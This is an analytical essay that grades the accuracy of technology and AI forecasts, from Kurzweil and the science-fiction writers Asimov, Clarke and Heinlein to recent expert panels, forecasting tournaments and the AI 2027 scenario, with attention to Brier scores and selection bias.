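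A prediction can be read so loosely that it was already true when it was made, and it shouldn't earn credit on that reading. Kurzweil said in 2005 that computers would disappear as separate objects by 2010, and later defended this by pointing to the spread of small devices. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* replies that on this reading computers had already disappeared when he spoke, since smartphones and pocket computers were on sale.

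### His predictions for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019. This time 34 volunteers gave 3,078 grades, and 24 of them graded every statement. The results were much worse. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) reports that 52% of the grades were flatly "false" and that grades on the false side outnumbered those on the true side by almost three to one.

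The graders agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they marked false. These predicted realistic virtual reality, including touch, and calls with three-dimensional images. The statement that society would still have an underclass got the best average grade. The second-best grade went to a more impressive prediction, that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption but privacy would remain a major issue because databases recorded almost everything they did.

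Kurzweil did better on software than on hardware or biology. He expected computer chips made of carbon nanotubes, but nanotubes did not replace silicon. He correctly expected neural networks to be widely used, at a time when many experts would have dismissed the idea.

Kurzweil's incorrect predictions for 2019 might only be wrong about timing, and some will probably come true later. For example, he expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely, which was false in 2019 but became true for a while in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. That change is weak evidence about his theory of technological progress. Most of his predictions also describe things that will stay invented once they exist, so his score would tend to rise with time even if he had little insight. A grader who ignores lateness would give a good score to almost anyone who predicted plenty of new technology.

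Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022, objected to adding up all the grades. Luu averaged the grades for each of the 105 statements and found that only three rounded to "true". But only 32 statements, or about 30%, round to "false", compared with 52% of individual grades. Averaging moves disputed statements toward the middle, which reduces the share rated "true" as well as the share rated "false". If eight graders choose "true" (1) and two choose "false" (5), the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true".

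Luu also graded Kurzweil's predictions independently, using a Wikipedia list that an admirer had cited in support of the 86% figure. Luu read each prediction as written, counted near misses as wrong, and judged only four of the 59 correct.

| Grader | Predictions | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, for 2009 | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements, for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
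| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of the same statements | 30% true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements, for 2019 | About 24% true or weakly true |
| Luu | 59 from Wikipedia, for various years | 7% |

The volunteers' figures are the most trustworthy, because several people graded each set under written rules and Armstrong published the data. They are still rough, because many graders came from the same online community and a grader who had never heard of a product might wrongly mark it as nonexistent. The drop from 42% to about 24% suggests that Kurzweil was less accurate over 20 years than over ten, though the graders and statements also changed.

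These percentages don't measure skill unless they are compared with a baseline forecast. "Computers will get faster" is easy to get right, and a forecaster can repeat it in many forms. Kurzweil's predictions about chips, supercomputers and laptops depended heavily on the same trend, so they were likely to succeed or fail together.

### Is AI always 20 years away?

Critics often say that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. The economist John Quiggin used the joke as the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), an October 2026 republication of his 2005 review of Kurzweil. The joke doesn't fit Kurzweil's own dates, which haven't changed, but it might fit the field as a whole.

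Armstrong and Sotala tested it on a database of 257 AI predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Ninety-five of these gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. The resulting dates were often 50 years apart.

The paper attributed 62 of the 95 forecasts to "experts" and 33 to "non-experts". Of the expert forecasts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert forecasts. If forecasters had spread their dates evenly over the next 50 years, about 20% would have fallen in that range. Armstrong and Sotala mentioned a common explanation, that a date 20 years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant but is unlikely to be proved wrong before the researcher's career ends.

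They also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 predicted AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the idea failed.

The most quoted finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts and non-experts made almost identical forecasts, was the result of a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached a forecast, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on researchers could be counted as an expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared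 in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that there had been a mistake.

Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by the forecaster's actual field.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups look quite different, although the data are sparse. Researchers working on AGI were the most optimistic. They may have known more about it, but people who think AGI is close also have more reason to work on it. After the correction, every group except "everyone else" still tended to choose dates 10 to 25 years away.

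That tendency doesn't prove that the forecasts were wrong. Only 15 of the 95 had failed when the paper came out, and most of those were old. The failed forecasts had much the same spread of dates as the rest, which is a reason to doubt the rest. But a 2012 forecast of AI in 16 to 25 years points to 2028–2037, so nobody can grade it yet.

Muehlhauser raised a more basic problem, selection bias. He sorted an edited collection of 65 of these forecasts by who had made them:

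- Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- Eighteen came from a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s and discussed the singularity on the same mailing lists, or kept in touch with people who did.
- Twenty-three came from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012.

Together these make up 46 of the 65, or about 70%. The 18 futurists influenced one another, so their forecasts provide much less information than 18 independent ones would. Kruel's interviewees were more varied, but they all answered at about the same time, so their answers can't show how opinion changed over the decades.

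The way the forecasts were collected probably explains this. The people who searched for them had been hired by the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of the 1990s futurists had cofounded the institute, and its website had published most of Kruel's interviews. These were the forecasts its researchers could most easily find. Muehlhauser came across others that weren't in the collection, and he suspected that people with contacts in machine learning would have assembled a rather different set. The collection therefore can't be used to determine what AI researchers in general expected, or how often their forecasts failed.

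### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics replied that nobody can predict that far ahead. He wanted a sample of forecasts that nobody had chosen for their accuracy, so he asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of science fiction. Although they were famous for their stories, Arb used only their nonfiction.

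Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and searched them for predictions about technology and its effects. Graders marked each one right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Karnofsky kept those that looked at least 30 years ahead. Many had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. His percentages leave out the ambiguous cases and near misses. In the last column below, they count as wrong.

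| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's percentage | Percentage if ambiguous counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov's successes were often detailed. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition. He also expected telephones to have screens for studying documents and reading books. But he thought ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983.

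Arb also rated how difficult each prediction was, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something that no trend suggested. On the hardest predictions (4 or 5), Clarke got 14 of 24 right, Asimov 10 of 21, and Heinlein 1 of 17. These ratings are useful but uncertain, because the graders already knew what had happened and a correct prediction can look obvious afterward.

Karnofsky called the overall record "fine", though he admitted that there was no clear standard for this. Leech, writing for Arb in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022), similarly judged it not great but not terrible. Karnofsky argued that if novelists' casual guesses come true nearly half the time, people should pay attention to more careful forecasts about AI. This is a reasonable argument against ignoring all long-range forecasts, but it doesn't show that forecasts about AI are as likely to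 be right, because many of the writers' correct predictions were about much less dramatic developments than human-level AI.

The grades depended on context as well as facts. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than 50 years. A reader pointed out that the first satellite flew eight years later and asked why Arb had marked the prediction wrong. In a reply to Karnofsky's essay, Arb's data collector explained that the passage was about old people retiring to the Moon, so Heinlein meant space travel for ordinary people. The same reader objected to Arb's grade of right for a prediction that a giant electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb changed the grade to ambiguous, though the reader thought the prediction was wrong.

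Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* later used a language model to find and grade the predictions in one Asimov article. Arb had found 14 predictions and the model found 15. Ten predictions were on both lists, and the model gave seven of those the same grade as Arb. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that another grader could easily change the percentages.

### Why Luu's verdict was harsher

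Luu also avoided choosing people for their successes by starting with Wikipedia's list of notable futurists. Among those with enough gradable predictions, the business speaker Patrick Dixon scored highest, at 10%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read. Luu thought that most predictions by John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler, two of the most famous futurists, were too vague to grade.

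Luu counted near misses as wrong, which explains some of the gap but can't explain most of it. In the last column of the table on the three writers, every ambiguous case counts as wrong, and their scores are still between 28% and 40%, far above 10%.

Luu also rejected some statements that Arb had counted as correct predictions. One, which Luu considered unfalsifiable, claimed that society "may well" use the computer's ability to foster creativity to the fullest. Others merely said that an existing trend would continue. Removing such statements lowers the score of any forecaster whose successes were vague or easy.

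Luu and Karnofsky also discussed different people, apart from Kurzweil, whose record Karnofsky called somewhere between mediocre and fine. Kurzweil and Kaku specialized in bold claims about rapid change, whereas Clarke got many of his points for predicting that progress would be unexciting, for instance that the first probes to other planets would not try to land. Luu's assessment of the futurists and Karnofsky's assessment of the novelists may therefore both be right.

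The two reviewers were also answering different questions. Only about 44% of the novelists' predictions that Arb could settle were right, so someone who bet on all of them at even odds would have lost money. But a person wondering what the next 50 years might bring could have learned something from Asimov, who correctly predicted that people would view documents on telephone screens, though he was wrong about hovering cars.

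Overconfidence is a separate problem. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* was among the most respected works of professional futurism, and a 2002 study judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Karnofsky considers this a decent result. But Muehlhauser interprets the authors as having been 90–95% confident. If they gave each forecast a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score was

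0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45

That is much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. The same forecasts would have been well calibrated with a stated chance of 45%. Most of the other forecasters here gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how many made the same mistake.

### What the more accurate forecasters did

The futurists with poor records tended to apply one big idea to everything. For Kurzweil it was exponential growth, and for Kaku it was often quantum physics. Around 2000, engineers expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop making computers faster at the old rate, and universities taught this to undergraduates. Kurzweil instead relied on the curve of past growth and predicted that growth would speed up.

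Luu contrasted the futurists with people who knew one field in detail. In 2004 Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon and later Google, made nine predictions about software, mostly for the next five to ten years. Luu scored them at 4.5 out of nine, which Yegge thought was too generous. In the mid-1990s Bill Gates and Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft wrote memos explaining how the web browser could become a more important platform than Windows. Their forecasts were too loosely dated to score, but the two men described the mechanism correctly. They also studied Microsoft's past mistakes, whereas Kurzweil kept using the same method after many of his predictions had failed.

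Detailed knowledge of an industry isn't enough to make a forecast accurate. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer had excellent information about the industry and still said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win significant market share.

The economist Bryan Caplan had the best record in Luu's review, winning all 23 of his bets. He waited for other people to make extreme claims and then bet against them on precise terms. He was sometimes lucky. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on January 31, 2020. His method is good for exposing bad forecasts but rarely for identifying a big change before most people expect it.

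Luu chose these successful forecasters from memory, partly because they had been right, so their records can't prove that their methods work. Large forecasting studies by the psychologist Philip Tetlock provide better evidence. His most accurate forecasters combined many sources of information, stated numerical probabilities and revised their opinions often. But they mostly answered questions about the next year or so, and in his earlier research expert accuracy fell toward chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

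Arb's data also suggest that it is easier to predict what a technology will be able to do than how it will affect the economy or culture. Of the three novelists, Asimov got 73% of his predictions about capabilities right and 32% of the rest, Clarke got 51% and 40%, and Heinlein got 41% and 19%. Capabilities depend mainly on what engineers can build, while the effects also depend on prices, laws and what people want. Dixon, for example, was right that telephone lines would get cheaper but wrong that households would therefore have many of them by 2005.

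## How well did recent numerical forecasts of AI progress do?

In most forecasting exercises since 2022, participants expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Their most accurate forecasts were of scores on well-known tests one year ahead. They greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue and progress in mathematics, and some overestimated how strongly the public and governments would react. Unlike Simon and Minsky, these forecasters attached numbers to their dates, so we can measure how far off they were.

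### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with questions about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on geopolitics. Over four stages, participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

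By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could grade 38 of the 172 questions. One of the biggest surprises came in July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

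Participants also underestimated language models on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing AI systems. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
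| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck than one, although they aren't fully independent, because much the same advances in AI lay behind all of them.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000.

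The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts missed by less on AI but by more on climate technology, so their better results on AI may reflect general optimism about technology more than special insight. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual participants did not beat either of two baseline forecasts, "no change" and "the current trend continues". "No change" was obviously wrong about the Olympiad, but many other questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Participants did beat educated members of the public by a wide margin. The median of everyone's forecasts was also much better than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but it did not beat the trend.

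Future tournaments could add AI systems as another baseline. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasting, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

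### One year ahead

Forecasters did better over a shorter period. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 responded. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the results with AI Digest and another group.

The respondents were far from typical. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

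| Measure | Value given in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 = expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
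| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. However, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model scored 24% on FrontierMath, so respondents who answered after the announcement had a much better starting point than 2%.

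Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the highest known score was 66.3%. It later corrected that score to 72.6%, so the forecast was almost 13 points too low. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, partly because some respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking.

The revenue forecast was the least accurate. It started from $4.7 billion, a figure that relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold in a year.

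AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI's ratings of the dangers from its models would rise. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training in biology. The graders ruled that all three ratings had risen. The Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for saying 50% each time.

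These respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone else, which probably made their benchmark forecasts more accurate. But they predicted only about half the revenue the companies earned.

### Forecasts by a standing panel of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, is a much more careful attempt to find out what specialists think. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer a new set of questions each month. In the early surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each set.

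AI has already reached several levels that the panel expected years later.

| Question | Median expert forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8, 2026 |

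Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more on FrontierMath by 2030. The September 2026 figure comes from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared its forecasts, including his own, with the results.

The programming forecast appears to have been off by five years, but the test was small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems. A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. No earlier model had solved more than one, though together they had solved three. The panel's forecast was still much too low, but each problem changes the score by about seven percentage points.

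The forecast of task length used a measure from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR times human experts on software tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before an AI system's success rate falls below 80%. When the panel's survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year and the median member of the public expected three. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

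Early results like these make the panel look more cautious than it was. If someone forecasts a score of 75% by 2030, a higher score in 2026 can show that the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030 ends. The first forecasts to be graded will therefore tend to be underestimates. This can't explain the size of the misses, however, since AI passed the FrontierMath forecast more than three years early.

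Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But Murphy and colleagues had given the forecasters an unreliable starting point, an estimate of 2% for November 2024 from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range whose midpoint was 4.1%. Forecasters who expected the share to double from 2% to 4% were therefore predicting a level that AI had probably already reached.

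Revenue again grew faster than forecasters expected. According to Todd, superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel, but his FrontierMath forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was still too low. He attributes the error to assuming that the faster progress of 2024 might partly fade and to misjudging the shape of the trend. Low scores tend to multiply, so going from 2% to 4% is about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first gain and keeps adding two points will soon be far too low.

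### A proof expected in 2054

The largest error in any of these exercises was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025.

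In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the remaining six problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's AI, Claude, and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The milestone came about 28 years before the median date.

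A median date can't be given a Brier score, because it doesn't include the probability the researchers gave to an earlier solution. LEAP's experts did give probabilities. Their median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The 10% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. Todd's forecast of 7% by December 2027 scores 0.86.

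The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving forecasts above 81% and another quarter below 30%. Murphy and colleagues found wide disagreement on other questions too. About half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A single median therefore doesn't show that some experts were much closer to the truth.

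The same proof can also count as a success on one question and not on another. LEAP's question counts proofs made with substantial help from AI, so the Riemann proof clearly qualifies. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting website, requires an AI system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided Claude for part of the work, so the Riemann proof may never meet both conditions. The median answer to the Metaculus question was December 2035 when 17 people had responded.

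### How fast is 65% of the pace?

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but their median estimates were later. Two of them have used the story's many numbers to measure how fast AI is progressing compared with the story.

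AI 2027 predicted that the leading AI company would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario came out. OpenAI, which was worth $300 billion at publication, reached that figure around October, after about six months, so its valuation rose at about a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The scenario also had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

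In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that overall progress was at roughly 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. This figure depends heavily on how they combined the results. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging within each category and then across categories gave between 58% and 66%.

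To see why, suppose, using invented numbers, that the seven computing predictions are exactly on pace. The other eight, two in each of four categories, are all progressing at 55% of the predicted pace.

- If each prediction counts equally, the average is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.55) / 15, or 76%.
- If each category counts equally, the average is (1 + 4 × 0.55) / 5, or 64%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category figure because they think computing power is a less direct sign of progress than what AI systems can do. That is reasonable, and it made their scenario look worse. But the choice of figure greatly affects the projected dates. An event that the scenario places 24 months after publication would take 37 months at a constant 65% of the scenario's pace and 29 months at 84%.

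*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% in August 2026. Some of the increase may be due to a change in which predictions were counted, since the update dropped those for computing power in late 2025 and for mid-2025 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, where the result had been disappointing. A fair comparison of the February and August figures would grade the same predictions both times.

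The choice of curve can matter as much as the weights. In February, METR's measure of task length was rising at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central version of the authors' forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The model's curve is a better guide to what the authors believed, but readers in 2025 saw the mistaken one, so an archive should record both.

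By November, AI appeared to be speeding up AI progress more than the scenario had predicted for that date. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*, and they moved their predicted dates earlier. METR's estimate was rough, and its researchers would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But if it is right, even these forecasters had been too cautious, because three months earlier the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

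### Technical and political forecasts

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021 called "What 2026 Looks Like". In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) checked the scenario's claims and found that most of the technical ones held up, while most of the political and cultural ones didn't.

Kokotajlo expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves as they reasoned, and then to act as agents. He also correctly forecast that by 2023 AI companies would earn enough to recoup training runs costing more than $100 million. He estimated that the largest training run in 2024 would use around 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which was about right.

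But he also expected a surge in AI propaganda, a prediction he now says he "basically missed" because the surge was smaller than he had feared. He thought the internet would split into ideological blocs, with separate online worlds for some religious groups, but it did not. He has also said he was probably wrong about AI changing people's political views.

Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that a reader who missed the date on Kokotajlo's essay might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he had a reason to praise its predecessor. Kokotajlo's essay is also famous partly because so much of it came true, which makes it a poor sample of what people predicted in 2021. Still, it covered five years in which AI changed enormously, and several of its technical claims were specific enough to be proved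 wrong.

*AI 2027* has a similar record. In its scenario, China brings its AI companies and their computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. The largest numerical error identified in the August review was an overestimate of public concern. The forecasters had relied on a poll that showed no increase, but wondered whether it was the right measure, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. AI Digest's respondents also overestimated public concern.

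Nardo attributes forecasters' success on technology to extending steady trends, even when the results sounded like science fiction, and says politics has no such trend to extend. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were also better at predicting capabilities than effects on society. But recent forecasters did not overestimate every effect outside the laboratory. They greatly underestimated revenue, and Todd notes that most correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on employment or economic output by now.

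### Does short-range accuracy predict good long-range judgment?

The tournament's organizers compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 graded questions with the same person's estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants' accuracy on these questions therefore offers little help in deciding whose views on AGI to trust, since accurate forecasters were no more likely than inaccurate ones to be worried or calm about the risks.

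Short-range accuracy could still be relevant. Most participants had similar scores, and only a few questions were about AI, so luck could easily hide a modest relationship. Nobody will know for decades whose views on risk are right, but neither side can claim support from its members' scores in this tournament.

Epoch AI found much the same in the AI Digest survey. Respondents who expected machines to outperform human workers at everything by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

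People can agree about progress on benchmarks but disagree about how much it reveals about progress toward AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who coauthored *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a cofounder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. This is a major difference between them, and a year of benchmark results won't settle it.

Long-range estimates therefore remain little more than informed opinion, even from a carefully chosen panel. In spring 2026, LEAP's organizers asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. They defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance implied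 by the median date gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050, somewhat below even odds.

Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, expert and superforecaster panelists both raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, with superforecasters raising theirs about twice as much. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by several kinds of experts, found that every group had moved its predicted dates for AGI closer in recent years, and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

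Some of the panel's long-range answers are hard to interpret. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the organizers had instead asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would give the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will call it rapid.

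The next large set of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' Brier score on the question will be 0.98 and the experts' 0.83. If not, both scores will be below 0.01.

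## How have prominent AI advocates and skeptics scored?

Since 2016, the best-known AI advocates' predictions have usually not come true on time, although some came true later. The best-known skeptics have been mostly right about robots, driverless cars and the unreliability of AI products, but mostly wrong about mathematics and company finances. Few people on either side gave probabilities for their predictions.

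### What the advocates said

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists, so people should stop training them | 2021 | Too early about the software, wrong about the jobs |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI will be smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AGI is "strikingly plausible" | 2027 | Open |
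| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Partly right for programming, late elsewhere |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed, possibly late |

Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this forecast as missed because the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

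The number of radiologists is good evidence against Hinton's advice but weak evidence about how well the software reads scans. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, so hospitals might hire more of them even if a program read every scan better than they did. By 2021 programs had matched specialists at a few narrow tasks, but none could do the whole job. Hinton expected the software too soon and assumed that good software would leave radiologists with too little to do.

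In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". He didn't say how to compare a program's intelligence with a person's, but at the end of 2025 no AI system could do everything an able person could. Taylor, who logs such statements each year, calls the guess "mostly false" in *2025 in AI predictions* and adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade. In 2025 Musk said that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure". If "for sure" means 100%, he will get a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, unless such a system appears by the end of 2026.

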